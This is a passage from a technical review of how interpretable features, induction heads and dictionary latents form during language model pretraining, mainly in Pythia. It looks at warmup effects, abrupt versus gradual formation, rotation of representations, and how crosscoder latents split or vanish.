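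The evidence for induction coming later is weaker than it looks, because the dates for induction heads and induction latents differ by a factor of ten. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, suggest that model size can't explain the difference. They measured when heads began to attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, in 35 models that included Pythia-6.9B. The number of weights made no significant difference. The number of training steps $U$ before induction heads start to form was well described by

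$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000$$

where $B$ is the number of text sequences in a batch and $C$ is the number of tokens in each sequence. With Pythia's values of 1,024 and 2,048, the formula gives about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. This is earlier than the date from Tigges and colleagues, partly because Aoyama and colleagues mark the point where the score begins to rise.

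Pythia can continue repeated sequences long before most of Ge and colleagues' induction latents appear, so those latents are a poor guide to when induction begins. The claim that previous-token features form before induction therefore rests mainly on how induction works and on the small model whose training Hoogland and colleagues divided into stages, where previous-token heads developed first.

Subject knowledge comes late, and Sawmya and colleagues found that latents for some subjects became active before others. Latents for physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy were slightly active from the first steps and rose steeply after about step 30,000. Those for history, biology, chemistry and business stayed at zero until about step 10,000. The researchers suggest that the first group benefits from how common numbers, symbols and formal language are in the training text. But a barely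 trained network has not learned any physics, so a physics latent that is active in the first steps is probably responding to something superficial, such as digits.

They also compared the finished Pythia models of ten sizes, after rotating each model's activations to line up with those of the largest. Fewer than 5% of the labelled concepts were active in models of up to 160 million weights, and about 95% were active at 410 million. A jump that large between neighbouring sizes is hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' finding that concept-level latents develop in much the same way in both models. The rotation would also be useful on earlier checkpoints of Pythia-12B, where it would show how much of the late rise in subject latents comes from features that had formed earlier but pointed in other directions.

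### Whether one feature needs another

The order in which features appear doesn't show that later features depend on earlier ones. A model could learn two unrelated patterns at different times because one is more common or more useful.

Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text, varying how often a token A reappears after an earlier "A B" and how often B then follows it again. Induction heads formed only when the two frequencies were high enough in combination. According to their fitted boundary, B has to follow about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens are such repeats of A, and about 89% of the time if only 1% are. The timing of induction in a language model could therefore depend on how useful copying is for predicting its training text, and not necessarily on which features the model already has.

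Induction does, however, depend on previous-token heads. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the mechanism into five steps, two for the previous-token head in the first layer and three for the induction head in the second. By controlling parts of small networks during training, it groups these steps into three subcircuits whose interaction produces the sudden improvement.

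Experiments on a finished model can't show this kind of dependency. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that removing an induction head from a trained model shows that the model needs it at that checkpoint, but not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. Researchers have to intervene during training to test that.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, did so with BERT, an older type of language model that learns to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. Its loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. At the start of the drop, some attention heads began to focus on a word's grammatical neighbours, such as the adjective attached to a noun. Accuracy on BLiMP, the grammar benchmark, jumped later in the same drop. The researchers then trained the model again with an extra term in the loss:

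$$L = L_{\text{masked}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i, j)$$

Here $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between words $i$ and $j$. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention to grammatical neighbours, and a negative one rewards it. When the penalty was applied throughout training, the jump in grammar did not occur.

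This is the best evidence in this literature that one development needs another. But the penalty also makes it harder for the model to use the words that matter most for agreement, and the ability could have failed for that reason alone. The experiment also concerns attention patterns, and nobody has yet run the equivalent on features found with dictionary learning.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also found that early structure can hinder other learning. Penalising the attention pattern for only the first 3,000 steps gave a better model at step 100,000, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Lifting the penalty at about step 6,000, when a competing strategy was forming, gave the worst results. An early feature may therefore delay some later features and make others possible.

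Dictionary studies provide little evidence on this question. Ge and colleagues note that the order they observed agrees with the known dependency of induction heads on previous-token heads, but they didn't intervene on either. Stecher and colleagues report a statistical test in which features form before they broaden during the first 1,000 steps. However, their seven checkpoints include only one interval in that period, so the test can't show which change came first.

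Tigges and colleagues have stronger evidence for particular tasks, where components formed close to the time the model learned the skills that depend on them. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name in indirect object identification, formed at 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the model learned the task. The model learned to complete a range of years with a later year soon after it formed induction heads, which that task uses. But some of these head scores are computed through the readout, and He and colleagues warn that such scores can change because the readout has changed.

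### The learning-rate warmup

Four of the studies in the table report a major change near step 1,000, but these aren't independent observations because all four used Pythia. In each, the change falls within the same learning-rate warmup, which ends at step 1,430, or 3 billion tokens.

If the size of an update is proportional to the learning rate, Pythia's weights have received the equivalent of roughly 92 updates at the peak learning rate by step 512, 350 by step 1,000 and 1,300 by step 2,000. The total grows fourteenfold across three neighbouring checkpoints. Any feature that needs a few hundred such updates would appear near step 1,000 in every Pythia model, and a different warmup would change when it appears.

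Comparing other models helps to separate the end of the warmup from the changes. The dates for induction heads in this table come from the formula of Aoyama and colleagues:

| Model | Warmup ends | Change | Approximate step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Step 1,430 | Most features begin to form | 1,000 |
| Pythia | Step 1,430 | Induction heads begin to form | 390 |
| GPT-2 with 50 million weights, batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens | About step 610 | Induction heads begin to form | 2,800 |
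| BERT | Step 10,000 | Attention to grammatical neighbours | 20,000 |

Induction heads start to form well before warmup ends in Pythia and long after it ends in the small GPT-2. BERT's change comes after twice as many steps as its warmup lasts. The end of warmup therefore doesn't trigger these changes in general, although a long warmup could still delay them. The formula has no term for warmup and fits all 35 models well, which suggests that any delay is modest. But the six Pythia models share one combination of batch size and sequence length, with far more tokens per step than the others, so the fitted exponents could include an effect of Pythia's long warmup. A better test would be to fit the formula to the GPT-2 models alone and then predict when induction heads form in Pythia.

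Ge and colleagues also saw features rise around step 1,000 in the GPT-2 model from the Mistral project. This counts against the warmup explanation only if that model's warmup ended at a clearly different point from Pythia's. The model was also trained on smaller batches than Pythia, with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. For that batch size, the formula predicts that induction heads start to form at about step 780, twice as late as in Pythia. If other features followed the same rule, GPT-2's would appear later in steps but earlier in tokens. Features reportedly appear around the same step in both models, but Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so a twofold difference could have been missed.

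The formula also implies that doubling the batch size makes induction heads form after 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens. Steps and tokens therefore both work for comparing timing within Pythia, but neither count carries over to a model family with a different batch size.

The available OLMo checkpoints can't settle the matter. Aoyama et al. excluded OLMo because they judged that induction heads had probably formed before its first checkpoint, which they place at 4 billion tokens. He et al. date the readout of OLMo-2-7B much later, but that result wasn't clearly above chance, and their run with half the usual warmup didn't track features in the activations.

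### Gradual or abrupt

Xu and colleagues concluded that features form gradually, Ge and colleagues saw both gradual and abrupt formation, and Sawmya and colleagues reported a rise of 56 percentage points between two checkpoints. The three groups measured different things. Xu and colleagues averaged over 25 tokens, which smooths out sudden changes. Sawmya and colleagues counted active concepts, and this count can jump when many slowly growing features pass a threshold together. Aoyama and colleagues give an example of a threshold effect in which the correct token rises from 50,257th to second place in a model's ranking, a large improvement that leaves accuracy at zero.

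The total loss is also an average, so it can hide abrupt changes in the same way. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a three-layer model to add three-digit numbers and measured the loss on each answer digit every 20 steps. They split each change in loss among different directions in the space of the model's weights, then grouped digits whose loss fell at the same time along one direction. In one of the resulting groups, 97% of the digits required carrying a one. When they grouped the digits by their ordinary loss curves, that share was at most 51% in any group. Over a third of the groups found using the split losses showed a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the total loss was already flat.

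Kangaslahti and colleagues found similar groups in a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia. One group contained places where the model predicts "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. This supports Elhage and colleagues' suspicion that smooth loss curves consist of many small jumps, at least in small models. However, Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough at the point where a curve bends most sharply. Every curve has such a point, so the dates show when each group improved but not how suddenly.

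Some skills may seem to appear abruptly because they depend on several gradual changes at once. Suppose that copying a sequence requires three parts and that its success rate is the product of their strengths. When each part is at 20% of full strength, copying works 0.8% of the time. This rises to 12.5% when each part is at 50%, and to 51% when each is at 80%. A dictionary that represents the parts separately would show steady growth, while a test of copying on the same checkpoints would show a late jump.

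The time axis also affects how suddenly a feature seems to form. Researchers usually plot training on a logarithmic scale, which gives steps 1,000 to 10,000 as much room as steps 10,000 to 100,000. A feature that grows at a constant rate and reaches full strength at step 100,000 has 1% of that strength at step 1,000 and 10% at step 10,000. On a logarithmic axis, its curve looks flat for most of the plot and then rises steeply. On a linear axis, a feature that takes 500 steps to form near step 1,000 looks like a vertical line, because 500 steps are only 0.3% of Pythia's run.

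Some sudden changes remain when the results are plotted differently. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues still saw the breaks in BERT when they replaced accuracy with continuous measures and the step number with the overall size of the weights. The training text can also affect how abrupt a transition is. When Aoyama and colleagues reduced the share of passages with repeated pairs of tokens, induction heads began to form at about the same step but strengthened more slowly.

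Even with the right measure and axis, sparse checkpoints give only an upper limit on how long a feature took to form. A feature that forms between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 took at most 488 steps, but one that forms between two neighbouring checkpoints late in Ge and colleagues' selection could have taken nearly 14,000. Reporting this limit in steps for each feature is therefore safer.

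## How much of the rotation and splitting of features is real

To date a feature or measure how long it takes to form, researchers have to recognise it from one checkpoint to the next. This is difficult when its direction changes, different latents represent it at different times, or its latent fades out. Each of these can reflect a change in the model, but they can also appear in a dictionary when the model has hardly changed.

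### Directions before and after step 1,000

Ge and colleagues compared each latent's decoder vectors between every pair of checkpoints. In the 98,304-latent crosscoder for Pythia-160M, the directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly orthogonal on average. After that the vectors turned slowly, and at the end of training they still had notable cosine similarity with their directions just after step 1,000.

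Unrelated vectors would also be nearly orthogonal, since the cosine of two random directions in 768 dimensions usually differs from 0 by only about 0.04. The averages cover emergent latents, which barely exist before step 1,000. The gate leaves an absent latent with a short decoder vector, whose direction has almost no effect on the reconstruction. Part of the sharp turn could therefore be the difference between a feature's direction and noise. Some latents are strong on both sides of step 1,000, because initialization features fade slowly, and these would give a fairer test. Repeating the calculation for latents whose norm exceeds the 0.3 cut-off at both step 512 and step 2,000 would require no new crosscoder.

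The slow turning afterwards is better evidence about the model, and it agrees with the drift that Xu and colleagues and Stecher and colleagues saw with other kinds of dictionary. Ge and colleagues start each latent with the same decoder vector at all 32 checkpoints, which favours similar directions. But the vectors did move apart around step 1,000, so the shared start doesn't force them to stay similar.

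### One feature moving or the whole space turning

Even a real change of direction may come from a single feature moving or from all the activations rotating together. Take a model with one direction for plural nouns and one for French text:

| | Plural nouns | French text | Cosine between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 |
| Later, after a common quarter turn | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 |
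| Later, after only the French direction moves | (1, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 |

In both later versions, the French direction is perpendicular to where it started, so tracking it alone can't distinguish the two cases. If both directions rotate together, the angle between them stays the same, and the model makes the same predictions if its later layers rotate to match. If only the French direction moves, a French token's component along the plural direction changes from 0.6 to −0.8, so the interference between the features changes.

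Orthogonal Procrustes alignment removes a common turn. It finds the rotation or reflection $R$ that best maps the activations at checkpoint $A$ onto those at checkpoint $B$:

$$R = \arg\min_{R^{\top}R = I} \lVert X^{A}R - X^{B} \rVert_F$$

Matching rows of $X^A$ and $X^B$ are the activations of the same token at the two checkpoints, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A researcher then applies $R$ to the early decoder vectors and compares them with the late ones. In the example, if both features had turned together, this would restore the cosine between each feature's early and late vectors to 1. If only one feature had moved, no rotation could do this for both, because a rotation preserves the angle between the two features.

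The comparison has to use data held out when fitting the rotation. In 768 dimensions, any set of 100 mutually perpendicular directions can be rotated exactly onto any other such set, so a rotation fitted to a few features would line them up even if they had moved independently.

Researchers can compare checkpoints without aligning them by using measures that don't depend on coordinates. For example, they can calculate the cosine between every pair of decoder vectors within each of two checkpoints and check whether the two sets of cosines agree.

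*Measured or Real?* (2026) compares the activations of an image network, ResNet-18, trained from several random seeds. The average correlation between the same activation entry in two seeds was 0.003. Fitting a rotation between the seeds on half of the test images raised the correlation on the other half to 0.813. Distances between pairs of images, which can be compared without alignment, had a correlation of 0.823. Nearly all of the apparent disagreement was therefore a difference in coordinates, but the paper compares separate training runs, not checkpoints of one run.

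### Tests on models in training

Ge and colleagues report no such test for Pythia. Their measure of total feature dimensionality is partial evidence. It depends only on lengths and angles within one checkpoint, so a common rotation can't change it. It fell and then rose around the turning point, so something other than a common rotation happened. But the growth of new latents also changes this measure, so it doesn't show that features present both before and after step 1,000 moved relative to one another.

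*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a preprint, provides the most direct test within a single run. It compares layer 3 of a Pythia-70M model at steps 3,000 and 143,000 by measuring how much of the variance in the activations a sparse autoencoder explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The autoencoder scored 0.907 on the checkpoint it was trained on and −0.86 on the other. A Procrustes rotation raised the second score to 0.73, recovering about 90% of the drop.

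The size of the fitted rotation gives a rough idea of how far a typical direction turned. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the average cosine between a direction and its rotated version is

$$1 - \frac{\lVert R - I \rVert_F^2}{2d}$$

where $I$ is the rotation that leaves everything in place. McCann's value for $\lVert R - I \rVert_F$ is 16.81 and $d$ is 512, so the average cosine is 0.72, or a turn of about 44 degrees. This may overstate the movement of features. McCann also tested a tiny transformer trained to track nested brackets. At its input embeddings, the fitted rotation between two late checkpoints was nearly as large as a random one (10.4, against 11.3), yet an autoencoder carried over well without any rotation. Activations there probably leave many directions unused, and the fit is arbitrary in those.

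Reconstruction is also an easy test to pass. In the bracket model, an autoencoder explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A good score after rotation therefore shows that the overall spread of the activations matches, but not that individual features match. When McCann compared Pythia-70M models from different seeds, rotation raised the reconstruction score to between 0.85 and 0.99, but the activity of the same latent in two models had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44. The preprint doesn't report this correlation for checkpoints, and its evidence for Pythia comes from one layer of one pair of checkpoints, both after step 1,000.

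Other results suggest that rotation is only part of the change. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fitted to a model fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A rotation corrected about half of the drift, but full recovery required a map that also stretches or skews some directions.

A model can stretch its coordinates without changing what it predicts. According to He and colleagues, Pythia's last normalisation step multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned gain. Suppose training doubles the gain for one entry and halves the matching entry in every row of the readout. A hidden state of (2, 3) becomes (4, 3) and a readout row of (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), so the logit is 5 both times. The row has turned by about 18 degrees, and since other rows turn by different amounts, a rotation can't undo the change.

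In the test closest to step 1,000, He and colleagues repeated their readout swaps on Pythia-1B's hidden states from steps 256 and 512, after rotating each readout to match the one from the same step as the states. On a sample of mostly English and Russian text, the step-512 readout still worked best for the step-256 states, and the step-1,000 readout for the step-512 states. A common rotation therefore can't explain why later readouts decode these states better. No comparable test covers the activations in which Ge and colleagues saw the sharp turn.

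### Latents that take turns

The clearest case of temporal splitting comes from the 98,304-latent crosscoder. Latents 66688, 53542 and 42307 all respond to long passages with repeated text and help the model continue repeated sequences. Each appears and disappears abruptly, with one unbroken period in between, and the three periods don't overlap. Viewed separately, their curves would look like several features forming and vanishing.

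Ge and colleagues then searched crosscoders of different sizes for decoder vectors that had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this concept. At each checkpoint after step 2,000, almost exactly one latent represented it. But as the dictionary size increased from 6,144 to 98,304 latents, more latents represented the concept at some point in the run. Splitting mostly affected latents that are active on many tokens.

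They describe such splits as rare but don't report a rate for the whole dictionary. Searching for latents with similar directions would also miss any split at step 1,000, because the directions before and after that step are nearly orthogonal. If the model kept a concept through that step but represented it in a new direction, the crosscoder could have an initialization latent that fades and an emergent latent that rises for the same concept. Some of the division between the two groups could therefore come from splitting. Comparing the tokens on which fading and rising latents are active would show how much.

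### Why the penalty allows splitting

As the French example showed, an L1 penalty is the same whether one latent represents a concept throughout or two latents represent it at different checkpoints. The penalty that Ge and colleagues use doesn't discourage splitting either. If a concept has a code of 2 on some token and a decoder norm of 1 at each of two checkpoints, each checkpoint adds tanh 2, or 0.96, so the total penalty is 1.93 in both cases. The additional penalty on frequently active latents makes no difference, because Ge and colleagues calculate frequency separately at each checkpoint.

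The formula that He and colleagues give for their readout crosscoder makes splitting cheaper. It averages a latent's use over all checkpoints before adding the extra charge, so a latent with average use $q$ costs $q(1 + q/0.01)$. Take a concept that is strongly active on 1% of the readout's rows at both of two checkpoints, which is close to the average use in their Pythia-160M dictionary:

- One latent has $q = 0.01$ and costs $0.01 \times 2 = 0.02$.
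- Two latents that cover one checkpoint each have $q = 0.005$ and cost $0.005 \times 1.5 = 0.0075$ each, or 0.015 together.

The split reduces the penalty by a quarter, or by about 40% for a concept active on 5% of rows. This could contribute to the number of early-decaying and late-emerging latents in the readout. It can't explain why splits in the activation crosscoder mostly affect frequently active latents, because the formula of Ge and colleagues doesn't include this reduction.

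In the activation crosscoder, only the limited number of latents discourages splitting. A larger dictionary has more room for a second latent, which is consistent with splitting increasing with dictionary size.

Some splits may still reflect a change in the model. Suppose a concept has a strength of 2 on each of two tokens at an early checkpoint, and strengths of 3 and 1 on those tokens at a later one. A single latent can't reproduce this, because the ratio between its strengths at the two checkpoints has to be the same for every token. Two latents can reproduce it exactly at about the same penalty. Ge and colleagues favour this explanation and suggest that features' patterns of activity become more refined during training. Since a crosscoder computes one code per token for all checkpoints, researchers can test the idea by comparing the codes of the latents in a split. The split is arbitrary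 if the codes are nearly proportional across tokens, but otherwise the model's use of the concept probably changed.

A TopK rule that counted active latents once per token, instead of once per checkpoint, would discourage the arbitrary splits, because a split pair would take up two of the $k$ places and a single latent only one. The square-root weighting that Lindsey and colleagues considered would have a similar effect.

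Splitting also shortens lifetimes. If three latents each cover a third of the checkpoints from step 1,000 onwards, each has a lifetime of 22% instead of 66%, and the dictionary shows three births and two deaths instead of one birth.

### What a vanished latent can mean

When dictionaries are fitted separately, a latent may seem to vanish only because the matching failed. A joint dictionary avoids matching but still requires a threshold for counting a latent as present, and the results depend on that threshold. A latent at 40% of its peak strength would count as absent under the threshold of 0.5 that He and colleagues use in their classification, but present under a threshold of 0.3.

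The rescaling can also make a latent look weaker when other parts of the activation are large, as happened with the token features in GPT-2. If the average activation doubles in length while a feature keeps its strength, the latent's norm could fall from 0.5 to 0.25, below the 0.3 cut-off.

The choice of checkpoints the dictionary covers can matter even more, as the early-decaying latents in the readout showed. For Pythia-1B, their share was 24.1% in He and colleagues' main crosscoder and 0.02% in one fitted only from step 256 onwards. The share was still 25.4% when the researchers cut the main crosscoder's curves to the same range, so leaving the first few steps out of the curves doesn't explain the difference.

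A dictionary may also be too small to keep a feature. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a condition under which a feature is safe. They assume that activations are sums of a fixed set of true features, only a few of them active at a time. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, with the features sorted from most to least common. A dictionary with $m$ latents and a nearly optimal reconstruction recovers feature $i$ if

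$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

The sum adds up the frequencies of all features beyond the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on dictionary size. Suppose $C = 2$ and a model has eight features, active on 40%, 20%, 10%, 5%, 2%, 1%, 1% and 1% of inputs. With four latents, the sum is 5%, so the dictionary is certain to recover features active on at least 10% of inputs, which are the first three.

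The theory doesn't deal with training, but it suggests how a feature could seem to disappear. If the model in the example learns ten more features, each active on 1% of inputs, the sum rises to 15% and the threshold to 30%. Only the most common feature is then guaranteed to be recovered. A new four-latent dictionary could miss the second and third, although the model represents them as before. It could also still recover them, because the condition doesn't rule out recovery below the threshold.

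Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-latent dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary for the same model, and common features were more likely to have such matches.

Some broad features disappeared and came back as the dictionary grew. In a 512-latent dictionary, one latent for the prefix "a" covered 88% to 100% of the cases in each of four narrower groups, "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, "ab", "ap" and "as" had latents of their own, and the "a" latent covered only 24% to 39% of the cases in those three groups. At much larger sizes, a latent for the broad feature returned. The drop in coverage disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many latents per input as the largest. If these dictionaries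 had come from successive checkpoints, a researcher could have concluded that the model lost the broad feature and learned it again.

Linear probes can help confirm that a feature is really lost. If the model has lost it, a probe trained on the later checkpoint should no longer predict the tokens on which the feature's latent was active. If the feature has split, the old latent's norm falls but the probe still works, because the concept is still there. Ge and colleagues' probe test used the 6,144-latent crosscoder, the size at which they found the least splitting. Running the same probes on the 98,304-latent crosscoder would show how many of its vanished latents correspond to lost features.

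The table lists the changes each method can detect and the false ones it can show. Without an extra test, none of the methods can distinguish a shared rotation of the features from features moving relative to one another.

| Method | Changes it can detect | False changes it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder for 32 checkpoints (Ge and colleagues) | Appearance, growth, fading and rotation of a feature | Births and deaths when latents take turns; a sharp turn when the latent was absent before; fading when other features grow |
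| Crosscoder for two or three checkpoints (Bayazit and colleagues) | Which latents matter for a task at each chosen checkpoint | Latents specific to one checkpoint, when the penalty shrinks a decoder vector or the crosscoder splits a concept |
| Crosscoder for the readout (He and colleagues) | When groups of vocabulary rows change together | Early decay that depends on the checkpoints included; splits, which the penalty makes cheaper |
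| Autoencoders with a warm start (Xu and colleagues) | Gradual change in what a latent responds to and in its direction | Continuity inherited from the previous dictionary; drift caused by further fitting |
| Dictionary fitted to the final checkpoint and frozen (Sawmya and colleagues) | When the finished model's directions become readable | Late births and temporary losses when features rotate |
| Separate autoencoders matched by activity (Stecher and colleagues) | Persistence and rotation of frequently active features | Births and deaths when two dictionaries divide the same activations differently |
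| Shares of latent types, without matching (Inaba and colleagues) | Growth or decline of a type of latent | Apparent merging when a dictionary of fixed size drops some latents to make room for others |
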